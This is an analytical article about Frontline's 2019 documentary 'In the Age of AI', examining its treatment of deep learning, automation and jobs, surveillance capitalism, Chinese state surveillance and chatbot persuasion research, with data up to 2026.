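# PBS Frontline's "In the Age of AI" (2019): automation, surveillance and the US–China rivalry

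## The film, how it explains AI and how it was received

Frontline's *In the Age of AI* is a documentary about artificial intelligence (AI), a little under two hours long, that the American public broadcaster PBS first showed on 5 November 2019. David Fanning and Neil Docherty wrote, produced and directed it. They treat AI as a force in business and politics, and ask how it is affecting jobs, privacy and the balance between the United States and China. Early on, the narrator, Will Lyman, predicts an age of prosperity, but also a growing gap between rich and poor, strain on democracy and a world split between two "AI superpowers". The rest of the film follows these themes quite closely.

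### Makers, money and release

Frontline is an investigative documentary series that the Boston station WGBH (now GBH) makes for PBS. In its press release for the film, Frontline (2019) described itself as the longest-running series of its kind on American television, with 91 Emmy Awards and 22 Peabody Awards. Fanning founded the series, but by 2019 Raney Aronson-Rath ran it and he was its "executive producer at large".

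Public television stations and American foundations paid for the film. The credits list the MacArthur, Ford, Abrams and Park foundations, a family trust and Frontline's own journalism fund, with major support from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money on to public media. No technology company is listed. The Corporation has since lost its federal funding, and Frontline wrote in its *2025 Impact Report* (2025) that this loss had "shattered the traditional financial model for public media".

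The credits list the Chinese Association for Radio, Film & TV as a "sponsor", separately from the film's funders. It appears under the production team for China, after the local camera crew and managers. The credits don't explain what the sponsor did. The listing alone is not evidence that the association had a say in the content, for which WGBH takes sole responsibility, and the film includes harsh testimony about the detention camps in Xinjiang.

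Viewers could stream the film free on the Frontline website and the PBS app from the day of the broadcast. Frontline released an audio version on 13 November, and the film appeared on YouTube on 2 December. Frontline began releasing its films on YouTube at the same time as on television only in 2020, as Aronson-Rath told The Media Odyssey Podcast in *FRONTLINE Puts PBS on YouTube*. PBS International's *In the Age of AI* page offers foreign broadcasters the film as a single two-hour programme or two one-hour programmes.

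### Five stories and two recurring witnesses

The film has five parts. The first, on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, consists largely of founders and executives demonstrating their products: Cao Xudong of the self-driving company Momenta, Jiao Ke of the lender Smart Finance, and a vice president of Megvii, which makes facial recognition software. Orville Schell, a China scholar at the Asia Society, and Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* explain the politics. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at Berkeley, is the only severe critic in this part.

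The second part moves to the United States and covers the promise of the technology. It features Alex Rodrigues, the 24-year-old head of the driverless-truck company Embark; Regina Barzilay and Constance Lehman, two Boston researchers working on breast cancer; and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who compares the present moment to the Industrial Revolution. The third part, on the future of work, is gloomier. It has the largest cast and the most people who neither work in technology nor study it. Shawn and Hope Cumbee, a trucking couple, and Harry Cripps, a car workers' union president in Saginaw, Michigan, appear beside economists and sociologists.

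The fourth part covers companies that collect and exploit personal data. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, dominates it. It also features Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor turned critic, and Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who campaigned for a privacy law in California. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt declined to take part. The fifth part returns to China to examine state surveillance, with Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch and the Uighur lawyer Nury Turkel. It then broadens to cover the contest between the United States and China.

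Kai-Fu Lee is one of two men who appear repeatedly in the film. A computer scientist from Taiwan, he took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, worked for Apple and Microsoft, ran Google's business in China and then started Sinovation, an investment firm in Beijing. The film relies on him more than anyone else to explain China and to predict job losses. It also takes from him the phrase "AI superpowers", his term for the United States and China as the two countries that dominate AI. The narrator points out that Lee makes a great deal of money from AI, invested early in Megvii and avoids criticising the Chinese government in his book.

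Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, helped develop the technique behind the AI the film covers. He explains it in the second part, worries in the fourth that its owners may turn it against democracy, and speaks last in the film. His concern on screen is with the people who control AI. The film spends almost no time on the possibility that people might lose control of it altogether.

### Deep learning in three examples

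The technique is deep learning, which uses layered artificial neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on, and the last layer produces an answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training means comparing the network's answer with the correct one, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over many examples.

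The film explains none of this. The narrator says only that deep learning "mimics the neural networks of the human brain", which is a loose comparison at best. Bengio gives a better explanation, saying that people cannot put into words most of what they know about the world. Programmers therefore cannot write that knowledge down as rules, and the computer has to learn it from examples.

Fanning and Docherty open the film with a 2016 match in Seoul, where AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, whom the film introduces as the world champion. The narrator mistakenly says that Go has more possible moves than there are atoms in the universe. The number of possible board positions does exceed the number of atoms, but the board has only 361 points where a player can put a stone. Because there are so many positions, no computer can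 win by checking them all, which is why the match mattered to computer scientists.

The best-known moment came in the second game, at move 37. One commentator called AlphaGo's choice "totally unthinkable", and another took it for a mistake. Kai-Fu Lee, who also commentated on the match, says it turned out to be brilliant. Nicholas Thompson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, explains that the program studied human games and then came up with creative moves. This doesn't explain how studying human play could lead to a move no human would make. After studying human games, AlphaGo played enormous numbers of games against versions of itself, and its training strengthened whatever led to wins, whether or not people played that way. During a match it also searched ahead through likely continuations. The narrator alludes to the self-play when he says that AlphaGo's makers had designed it "to teach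 itself".

He also calls the match the public unveiling of deep learning, although the film's second example is three years older. In 2013 DeepMind's scientists set a program to play Breakout, an Atari video game in which the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They gave it no human games to study, only the goal of winning. After 100 games it could hit the ball, and after 300 it did so better than a human player. After 500 it had learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball up behind the bricks, where it knocks out many of them at once.

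The Breakout sequence is the best explanation in the film, because viewers can watch the program's behaviour change and see that nobody programmed the tunnel. It is much weaker as evidence for what comes next, when Amy Webb, a New York University professor and technology forecaster, hopes for unexpected solutions to climate change and incurable cancers. Breakout has an exact, immediate score, and a program can play it as often as its makers like. A cancer treatment has none of these advantages, and the film doesn't suggest how to get from the first kind of problem to the second.

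The third example concerns a real disease, breast cancer. Barzilay, who works on AI at MIT, learned in 2014 that she had it. She asked her doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital whether they could have found it sooner, and they could not answer. She and Lehman, the hospital's head of breast imaging, then set about getting access to thousands of mammograms and patient records. The software is trained on old images for which the outcome is already known. It looks for patterns of pixels associated with a later cancer, including ones too faint or too complicated for a radiologist to describe.

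They first tried the method on women who had had surgery for a type of high-risk lesion. Only about 10% of these women turned out to have cancer, so most had not needed the operation. Lehman says the software could identify those who did. The next aim was to predict from a mammogram whether a woman would develop cancer within five years. No one in the film says how often the software was wrong in either case. This is a serious omission, because a program that classified every woman in the first group as healthy would be right about 90% of the time but miss every tumour.

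The film also shows less benign uses of the same kind of learning from known outcomes. Smart Finance, a Chinese lender, uses 5,000 features of an applicant's data to decide on a loan in about eight seconds. One feature is how well the applicant keeps a phone charged. People with low batteries turned out to default more often, and the company can use that pattern without knowing what causes it.

### Audience, awards and reviews

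On 19 December 2019, six weeks after the premiere, Frontline (2019) ranked the film third among the more than 20 new documentaries it had released that year, behind *Trump's Trade War* and *The Crown Prince of Saudi Arabia*. The ranking combined streams on the PBS player, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter but excluded television, and Frontline published the order without the totals.

Most of the film's audience has probably since come from YouTube, where it had roughly 27 million views around the start of 2026. Aronson-Rath told The Media Odyssey Podcast that a Frontline film now averages about 1.4 million television viewers in its first week. She put two of the series' biggest YouTube successes at 42 million and 27 million views.

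A view may cover only part of the film, though. According to GBH (2023), people watched Frontline programmes on YouTube 217 million times in 2022, for a total of 99.6 million hours, or about 27 minutes per view. If views of this film were close to that average, a typical one covered a quarter of it and ended well before the material on Zuboff or Xinjiang.

In 2020 the Emmys listed the film among five nominees for Outstanding Business and Economic Documentary. The nomination was one of 15 for Frontline that year, as Blatt (2020) announced in *FRONTLINE Nominated for 15 Emmy Awards*. The award went to "The Myth of the Medallion", an episode of *The Weekly*. The Emmys had a separate category for science and technology, but "business and economic documentary" is a fair description of the film.

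Reviews of the film are hard to find, and the available ones are short and favourable. A futurist blogger writing as Socrates (2019), in *In the Age of AI [full film]* called it "probably the best documentary that I have seen on Artificial Intelligence" and liked that it dealt with AI as companies and governments actually use it. He added that it supported his own thesis that the future is worse than people think. South Dakota's public broadcaster, SDPB, called it "fascinating and frightening" in *In The Moment* (2019), but SDPB was showing the film that evening and had Docherty on air to promote it.

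*In the Age of AI*, Clendenin's review for the web magazine *Journey with Jesus*, recommended the film to non-technical people as an "excellent if terrifying introduction". He also came away believing that AI could predict breast cancer "with near perfect accuracy" and that driverless lorries were "already here". The film contains no accuracy figure for the cancer software, and the Embark truck has a driver in the cab. His mistakes are easy to make after two hours in which inventors describe their inventions and hardly anyone gives an error rate.

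Viewer ratings are of little help in judging how the film was received. Prime Video's page for *In the Age of AI* shows an IMDb score of 8.1 out of 10, but the score may well be for the whole Frontline series, because the English version of the page puts the year 1983 beside it, which is when Frontline began.

Teachers and the American government have both taken up the film. AI4K12's *In the Age of AI* entry, in a list of resources for teaching schoolchildren about AI, recommends it for "high school and up". The U.S. Department of State's *In the Age of A.I. Movie Kit for American Spaces* is a guide for screenings at the cultural centres the department supports abroad. It includes a vocabulary list and discussion questions, such as why the film opens and closes with Go. The kit lists two overarching themes, the transformation of work and the effect on civil liberties, but not the rivalry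 with China, which Frontline mentioned first in its own press release.

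## Automation and jobs

The film introduces the threat to jobs with a self-driving Embark truck that hauls appliances across the Southwest on Interstate 10 with a driver in the cab. Alex Rodrigues, Embark's chief executive, expects trucks with nobody inside to be moving freight within a few years and then to spread to more routes and worse weather. "We're talking less than half a decade," he says. He tells customers he can halve their shipping costs.

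### Driverless trucks

Steve Viscelli, a University of Pennsylvania sociologist who drove a truck for his research, says in the film that labour is about a third of the cost in many trucking operations. At that share, a $300 haul would cost $200 without the driver, but Rodrigues is promising $150. He expects much of the extra saving to come from longer hours, because federal law limits a driver to 11 hours at the wheel and a driverless truck could run around the clock. Running a truck twice as long spreads daily costs, such as insurance and loan payments, over twice as many miles. This would save $50 only if those daily costs made up $100 of the remaining $200. Halving the bill was a very optimistic sales pitch, because fuel costs the same per mile at night, trucks that run longer wear out sooner, and the sensors and remote staff cost money too.

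Hope and Shawn Cumbee, a trucking couple from Michigan, took in $150,000 in a year, spent $100,000 of it on fuel, and kept about $22,000 after maintenance and a $13,000 engine failure. Because fuel alone took up two thirds of their revenue, no self-driving system could have halved the cost of their hauls. These figures cover one truck in a bad year, and a large fleet's costs will differ. The Cumbees were already poor before they faced any competition from self-driving trucks. Viscelli says truckers earned the equivalent of more than $100,000 a year when Congress deregulated the industry in 1980, and a little over $40,000 by the time of the film, a fall he blames on the collapse of unionised trucking.

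Viscelli estimates that companies could automate about 300,000 trucking jobs "to some significant extent", a small share in a country with around two million heavy-truck drivers. Shawn Cumbee doubts that a computer will ever handle cities or back into a loading dock. Embark's plan was partly consistent with his view, since its software drove only from one motorway exit to another.

Embark did not last the half-decade. It raised $614 million when it went public in 2021, according to Robotics 24/7's *Applied Intuition to Acquire Embark Technology to Enhance Autonomous Vehicle Portfolio*. In March 2023 it laid off 70% of its staff, and that August Applied Intuition (2023), which makes software for developing autonomous vehicles, completed its purchase of Embark for about $71 million. FreightWaves reported in *Embark Technology goes private in $71M deal* that Embark retired its 24 trucks as part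 of the deal, after 1.5 million miles of highway driving under human supervision.

Other companies got further. Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, began commercial runs with nobody aboard in May 2025, a few months after Rodrigues's deadline. Within weeks Paccar, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs. On 29 July 2026 Aurora had 25 trucks operating, but only "a handful" were a newer model from another manufacturer, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The number of trucks running with nobody aboard may therefore have been well below 25. Aurora lost $270 million for the quarter on revenue of $2 million.

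Aurora's rival Kodiak had ten driverless trucks working for Atlas Energy Solutions in late 2025, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. By September 2026 it had not yet started driverless long-haul service but still hoped to by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Together the two companies had about 35 driverless trucks, on counts taken several months apart. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) set a target of more than 200 for the end of 2026 and reported just over 250,000 driverless miles by that January. A long-haul driver covers very roughly 100,000 miles a year, so in about nine months Aurora's trucks had driven about as far as three or four drivers would.

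The argument about hours has held up better than the timetable. Aurora's second route runs 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, and Trucking Dive reported that drivers struggle to finish it in a day. They would have to average about 55 miles an hour for the full 11 hours they are allowed to drive. A truck that doesn't have to stop for a driver to sleep is worth something to a shipper on that route, even if it isn't much cheaper per mile.

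Self-driving trucks have lagged behind robotaxis, which Waymo was running in ten American metropolitan areas by September 2026. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, blames regulation first. A taxi company can start in one city that welcomes it, but trucks cross state lines and have to satisfy each state's rules. Companies also worried about heavy vehicles failing at motorway speed, although Fong thinks better sensors have largely dealt with that. California did not allow testing until April 2026. The Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, and days later the state issued its first permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, as Popa reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

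So far, immigration policy has affected the job market for truckers more than AI has. The industry is short of drivers, which Fong attributes to a federal crackdown on commercial licences held by foreign nationals and to stricter English tests. Fong also notes that drivers' wages have recently risen.

### Factories and offshoring

Harry Cripps, the union president in Saginaw, Michigan, describes a car plant that employed about 7,500 members of his union in the 1970s and now employs about 700. The city's poverty rate is above 30%. Cripps blames automation. The robot industry disagrees, and the film doesn't resolve the dispute.

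Mike Cicco, who runs the American arm of the Japanese robot maker FANUC, describes a factory that automates a job so that two people can do what five did. The factory then makes twice as many parts, and may need two more forklift drivers or quality inspectors to handle them. Cripps replies that factories buy robots to stay competitive and that the displaced workers don't get their jobs back.

Cicco's own figures support Cripps. Output doubles while the workforce falls from five to four. If the factory can't sell the extra parts, it needs only two workers. To keep all five, it would have to sell two and a half times as many parts as before. If wages are 30% of the cost of making a part, cutting labour per part by 60% lowers that cost by 18%, excluding the cost of the robot. An 18% price cut would rarely raise sales that much unless the factory took customers from a competitor, whose workers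 would then lose their jobs instead.

Demand sometimes grows enough to offset the jobs lost to automation. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, gives the example of bank tellers in Todd (2019), *The Jobs Robots Can't Do (At Least Not Yet)*, an article Frontline published alongside the film. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The number of tellers rose nearly in step with the number of machines. Since the late 2000s, however, customers have moved to banking by phone, banks have closed branches, and the number of American tellers has fallen by more than a third.

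Automation is unlikely to explain all of Saginaw's job losses. If the plant still makes as much as it did in the 1970s, output per worker must have grown nearly elevenfold, or more than 5% a year for over 40 years. In American manufacturing as a whole, it grew about 3% a year in the better decades. The film gives no output figure, but the plant probably makes less than it used to, or buys parts that its own workers once made.

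The film's most contestable economic claim comes when the narrator says flatly that most of the job loss "isn't because of offshoring", or moving work abroad. He relies on Mike Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, who attributes "maybe 20%" of the loss to offshoring and most of the rest to automation or productivity growth. Hicks and his colleague Srikant Devaraj had published a similar estimate in 2015, in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*. They calculated that producing the factory output of 2010 at the productivity of 2000 would have taken nearly 21 million workers. The real workforce was about 12 million, and they concluded that productivity growth accounted for most of the difference.

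Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, challenged this kind of calculation in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018). Most of the apparent growth in output came from one industry, computers and electronics. Government statisticians count a faster computer as more output, even if the same number of people assemble it. Without that industry, factory output had hardly grown since 2000, and there was little sign that robots had replaced millions of workers. Moving work abroad can also raise measured productivity, because the least productive jobs tend to go first.

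The timing also fits poorly with Hicks's account. Productivity rose through the 1990s while factory employment stayed fairly steady at around 17 million. Employment then fell by more than five million between 2000 and 2010. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese imports had eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, counting suppliers and local businesses as well as factories. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later estimated that industrial robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007.

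None of this proves that 20% is far too low. In an earlier study, Autor and two colleagues attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition, which is close to Hicks's figure. His estimate for automation is weaker because it includes every loss that trade doesn't explain, even those caused by recessions, changes in what people buy and factory closures.

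Whether a job was lost to trade or to automation matters a good deal for policy, because a tariff might bring back work that went to China but can't bring back work that a machine now does in Michigan. The cause may make little difference to the laid-off worker. Emily Wornell, a sociologist who works with Hicks, says that people who lose a job through no fault of their own face a higher risk of death for more than 20 years, and that their children do worse at school.

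### Forecasts and the 47% figure

The best-known number in the film comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 study by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the computer scientist Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The film includes Frey's caution about the figure but not the method used to calculate it.

Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations from O*NET, an American government database that describes what each job involves. They and a group of machine learning researchers marked 70 of these by hand, giving each a 1 if they thought a computer could do the whole job and a 0 if not. Frey and Osborne also picked nine O*NET measures of things machines did badly, such as finger dexterity, negotiation and originality. They fitted a statistical model to relate these measures to the 70 marks, then used it to estimate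 the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

The number is therefore an estimate of what computers might be able to do. It doesn't account for whether employers would find a machine cheaper than a person, how quickly they would buy one, or what new jobs might appear. Frey says in the film that the jobs were "potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years", and he told Todd that the paper "did not really say" they would all disappear within 10 to 20 years. This is fair, but he leaves out that the sentence in the original paper continues with "perhaps a decade or two", which is where the headline writers got their dates.

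In *Behind the Headline Number*, published in October 2019, just before the broadcast, University of Melbourne economists Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland objected that the result depends heavily on the 70 marks, which were subjective judgements. If those judgements are wrong, a program trained on them will extend the errors to the other 632 occupations, even though the statistics look objective. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, economists writing for the OECD, had pointed out in 2016 that people in the same occupation do different things, and that many jobs that look automatable include tasks that aren't, such as dealing with clients. When they looked at the tasks individual workers reported, the share of jobs at high risk across 21 countries fell to 9%.

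Frey's list of what machines can't do is also out of date. In 2019 he still thought that creating poetry, music, recipes and jokes, along with public relations, required people. AI models now do all of these on request, while surgery and work in cluttered homes, his examples of jobs that need good hands and eyes, have changed far less.

Kai-Fu Lee was more accurate on this point. He says in the film that AI will "somewhat or extremely" threaten about half of all jobs in the next 15 years or so, meaning by about the mid-2030s. "Somewhat threatened" is too vague to test. But Lee also says white-collar work will be easier to automate because software alone can do it, whereas blue-collar work often needs hand-eye coordination that robots lack. He names reporters, traders, telemarketers, customer service staff and analysts.

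Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, accepts that half of today's jobs may disappear but isn't alarmed. He says half the jobs people did 20 to 40 years ago have already disappeared, including those of lift operators and rooms full of secretaries. Lee replies that history is a guide only when similar events repeat, and that only steam, electricity and the computer were on the scale of AI. Three cases are probably too few to support either man strongly, but all three ended with more people in work than before, which helps Kaplan's argument a little.

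Frey worries more about how long the adjustment takes. He says that wages in the British Industrial Revolution "didn't grow for nine decades", which is among the more pessimistic views held by historians. Robert Allen found in a 2009 paper that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Even on Allen's figures, a weaver could have worked an entire lifetime before seeing the benefits.

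Molly Kinder, then at the think tank New America, says discussions of automation nearly always show a man on a factory floor or a truck driver, while women hold a disproportionate share of the jobs most at risk, as cashiers, fast-food workers, and payroll and personnel clerks. Her criticism applies to the film too, which spends a long while with truckers and car workers before she appears. Kinder also argues that few people can afford to retrain, since half of Americans couldn't cover an unexpected $400 expense. That share is too high. In the Federal Reserve's survey for 2018, 61% said they would pay such a bill with cash or its equivalent, 27% would borrow or sell something, and 12% could not pay at all. Most respondents would still be unable to go a few months without wages.

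### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

Kinder later helped to check the predictions in a study published in October 2025 with colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* compared how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 with how fast it changed when computers and the internet arrived. They found no discernible disruption. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early internet years, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official pay records, and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours up to 2024.

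Averages like these can hide falling employment among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford, used payroll records to track employment by age and exposure to AI. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

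More recent figures show a similar pattern. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in November 2026 in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, with few layoffs. The report offers AI as a possible cause, but the decline began rather early for that. Few companies had done much with ChatGPT five months after its release, and companies were also dealing with higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. AI more plausibly explains why the decline continued than why it started.

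Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published in December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out people who were never hired, and it depends on companies reporting their reasons honestly, though blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales. Goldman sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data centres have pushed construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend.

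Lee was right about which workers AI would affect first. About halfway through his 15-year period, there is no sign that his forecast for half of all jobs is coming true, though the models have improved so much since 2025 that the Yale and Danish results may already be out of date.

### Inequality

The jobs part of the film closes with a graph of wealth in the United States. The narrator says the richest 1% once owned a small share and middle and lower earners the largest, until the lines crossed 15 years ago. The technology in this film did not cause that crossing, which happened in about 2004, some eight years before deep learning had its first big success in recognising images. Lee concedes that the gap "may not be specifically related to AI" and predicts only that AI will make it worse.

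Kaplan says automation could widen inequality by replacing labour with capital, so that more of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. "Karl Marx was right," he says. There is decent evidence that earlier automation also widened the gaps between workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated in 2022 that 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure over four decades came from falling relative pay among groups who did routine work in industries that were automating quickly. This is the strongest support for the film's claim, but it concerns industrial robots and office software more than AI.

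Generative AI could have a different effect within an occupation. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by about a third and the most experienced hardly at all, apparently because the software passed on what the best agents did. That narrows the gap between good and bad agents. But the study measured problems solved, and the company could use the gain to raise agents' pay, increase its profit, or hire fewer novices.

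## Surveillance by companies and by the Chinese state

The film covers American technology companies and the Chinese state in separate parts, but their methods are similar. Both record what people do, use the record to predict what each person will do next, and act on the prediction. Smart Finance, the Chinese lender that checks applicants' phone batteries, does all three.

An applicant opens the app, chooses how much to borrow and for how long, and provides personal data. Jiao Ke, the company's chief executive, says a bank might use ten features of an applicant, while his software uses 5,000, including how confidently the person types. The software compares these features with the records of earlier borrowers to estimate the risk of default, and the company grants or refuses the loan.

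Jiao's claim is plausible. In a 2020 paper, Tobias Berg and three colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. To predict who would default, they used ten traces that customers leave on a website, such as the type of device, the email provider and the time of day. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, their method identified the defaulter about 70% of the time, slightly more often than a credit bureau's score did. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the method is useful to a lender but still wrong about a lot of people. Frontline gives no error rate for Smart Finance. The company can't fully know it, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

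A mistake here costs somebody a loan. In Xinjiang, police have used the same three steps to decide whom to detain.

### Surveillance capitalism and its critics

Zuboff calls the commercial version "surveillance capitalism", in which companies record people's behaviour, predict what they will do and sell the predictions. She says it uses private experience as its raw material, much as earlier capitalism turned nature into land and human activity into labour for sale.

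Zuboff's main example is Google. Its founders disliked advertising and thought it would corrupt a search engine, but after the dot-com crash their investors wanted revenue. Google already had logs of what people searched for and clicked on, which engineers had regarded as waste, or "digital exhaust". It found that these logs could help predict which advertisement a person would click. She says the company kept the method and the profits secret until it went public in 2004.

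Google's revenue rose 3,590% from 2001 to 2004, from $86 million to $3.2 billion. She gives that figure for 2000 to 2004, but the percentage increase over that period was more than four times as large.

Zuboff is less convincing on where Google's money came from. Much of its early advertising depended on the words a person had just typed. Someone who searches for flights to Rome is a good prospect for an airline, whatever else Google knows about them. Google did learn from its logs which advertisements people clicked, but it didn't start choosing advertisements by users' interests across other websites until 2009. Zuboff cites a 2003 patent application as evidence of earlier profiling. The application is good evidence that the engineers had profiling in mind, but weaker evidence that the company did it.

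A later jury verdict supports the film's claims about how much data companies collect. McNamee says in the film that they even wanted data on women's menstrual cycles. In August 2025, a California jury found that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had illegally collected such data from users of the period-tracking app Flo.

The best objection to Zuboff is that she overestimates what companies can do with the data. Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that she believes their sales talk. Google and Facebook tell advertisers that they can predict and change behaviour, because that is what advertisers pay for. Doctorow thinks their power comes mostly from monopoly, since people have few other places to search or to find their friends. Zuboff can reply that monitoring people's private lives is wrong even if the advertisements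 don't work. But the film also claims that the advertisements work very well, and Facebook's own experiments are a fair test of that claim.

### Facebook's experiments on voting and mood

The narrator says that in 2010 Facebook "experimented with AI's predictive powers" to get people to vote, but the experiment involved no such prediction. Bond, Fariss and colleagues describe it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). They randomly assigned American adults who used Facebook on election day to three groups. About 60 million saw a banner with an "I Voted" button, a link to polling places and the faces of friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 saw the banner without the faces, and about 613,000 saw no banner.

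The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The banner without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the faces produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through users' close friends. The total of 340,000 is about 0.6% of the users in the experiment, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. Most of that total depends on the estimate for close friends, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

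In the film, Mactaggart worries that companies could swing a close presidential election. Donald Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes in 2016. If Facebook's banner had been equally effective there, it would have produced about 11,000 votes, or about half as many if Facebook had shown it only to one party's supporters. Even the smaller number is a disturbing amount of influence for a company to get from a single day's banner.

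In a second experiment, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered what 689,003 people saw on Facebook for a week in January 2012. For some users, Facebook hid between 10% and 90% of friends' posts that contained positive words. These users then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. When Facebook hid negative posts instead, negative words fell by a similar amount. The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. The film says Facebook found it could "make users happy or sad", but the researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt.

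Zuboff says Facebook boasted of changing behaviour without users' awareness. Her description is true of the second experiment but fits the first poorly, since that one used a banner at the top of the page. The second experiment caused more trouble because nobody had asked the users' permission. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have followed the usual principles of informed consent.

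### Cambridge Analytica

Zuboff and the narrator present Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, as proof that a billionaire could use the same methods to "upend our democracy". The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, gave its final account of the company after examining 700 terabytes of data over three years.

Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic, made a personality quiz that about 300,000 Facebook users took. The quiz app also collected data on their friends, bringing the total to up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz answers and the pages people had "liked" to model personality, then applied the model to friends who had never taken the quiz. Cambridge Analytica matched the results to about 30 million American voters, added scores for traits such as partisanship, and grouped similar people to target them with advertising.

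The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found little that was special about Cambridge Analytica's methods. The company mostly used free, standard software, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to build the models. Some of its staff doubted its public claims. It also seems to have exaggerated when it claimed to have 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans.

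The narrator says the purpose was to manipulate voters in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 presidential election. The regulator found no involvement in the referendum beyond early enquiries about UK Independence Party data, and the Facebook data that Kogan supplied was about American voters.

The regulator did not measure whether the advertising changed any votes. A former member of the parliamentary committee that requested the findings complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that they were narrow and neglected newer evidence, including reports that Trump's campaign had tried to deter Black people from voting. But there was already good reason to doubt a large effect, because in 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and found that advertising and canvassing in general elections had an average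 persuasive effect of about zero.

### Persuasion by newer AI

Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, says in the film that Cambridge Analytica used "old-school" data science and that newer tools would be much better at manipulation. Experiments with chatbots suggest that she was right about the tools, but that personal data adds little to their effectiveness.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a study of 12,988 people, run in August 2025, that compared chatbots with a short campaign video on immigration. A conversation with a chatbot raised support for the policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation had seven turns. An earlier study with an older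 model had found no difference between chatbots and advertisements.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Giving the chatbot information about the person, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, added less than half a percentage point to its persuasive effect on average. Telling it to use many facts in its arguments added more than two points. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 40% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

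This weakens the film's claim that the power to manipulate voters comes from intimate knowledge of each one. A model that had read years of someone's messages might do better than one given a dozen facts about them, but nothing in these results suggests the difference would be dramatic.

Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions, and signing rose by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, so a campaign that knew who they were could avoid many wasted conversations.

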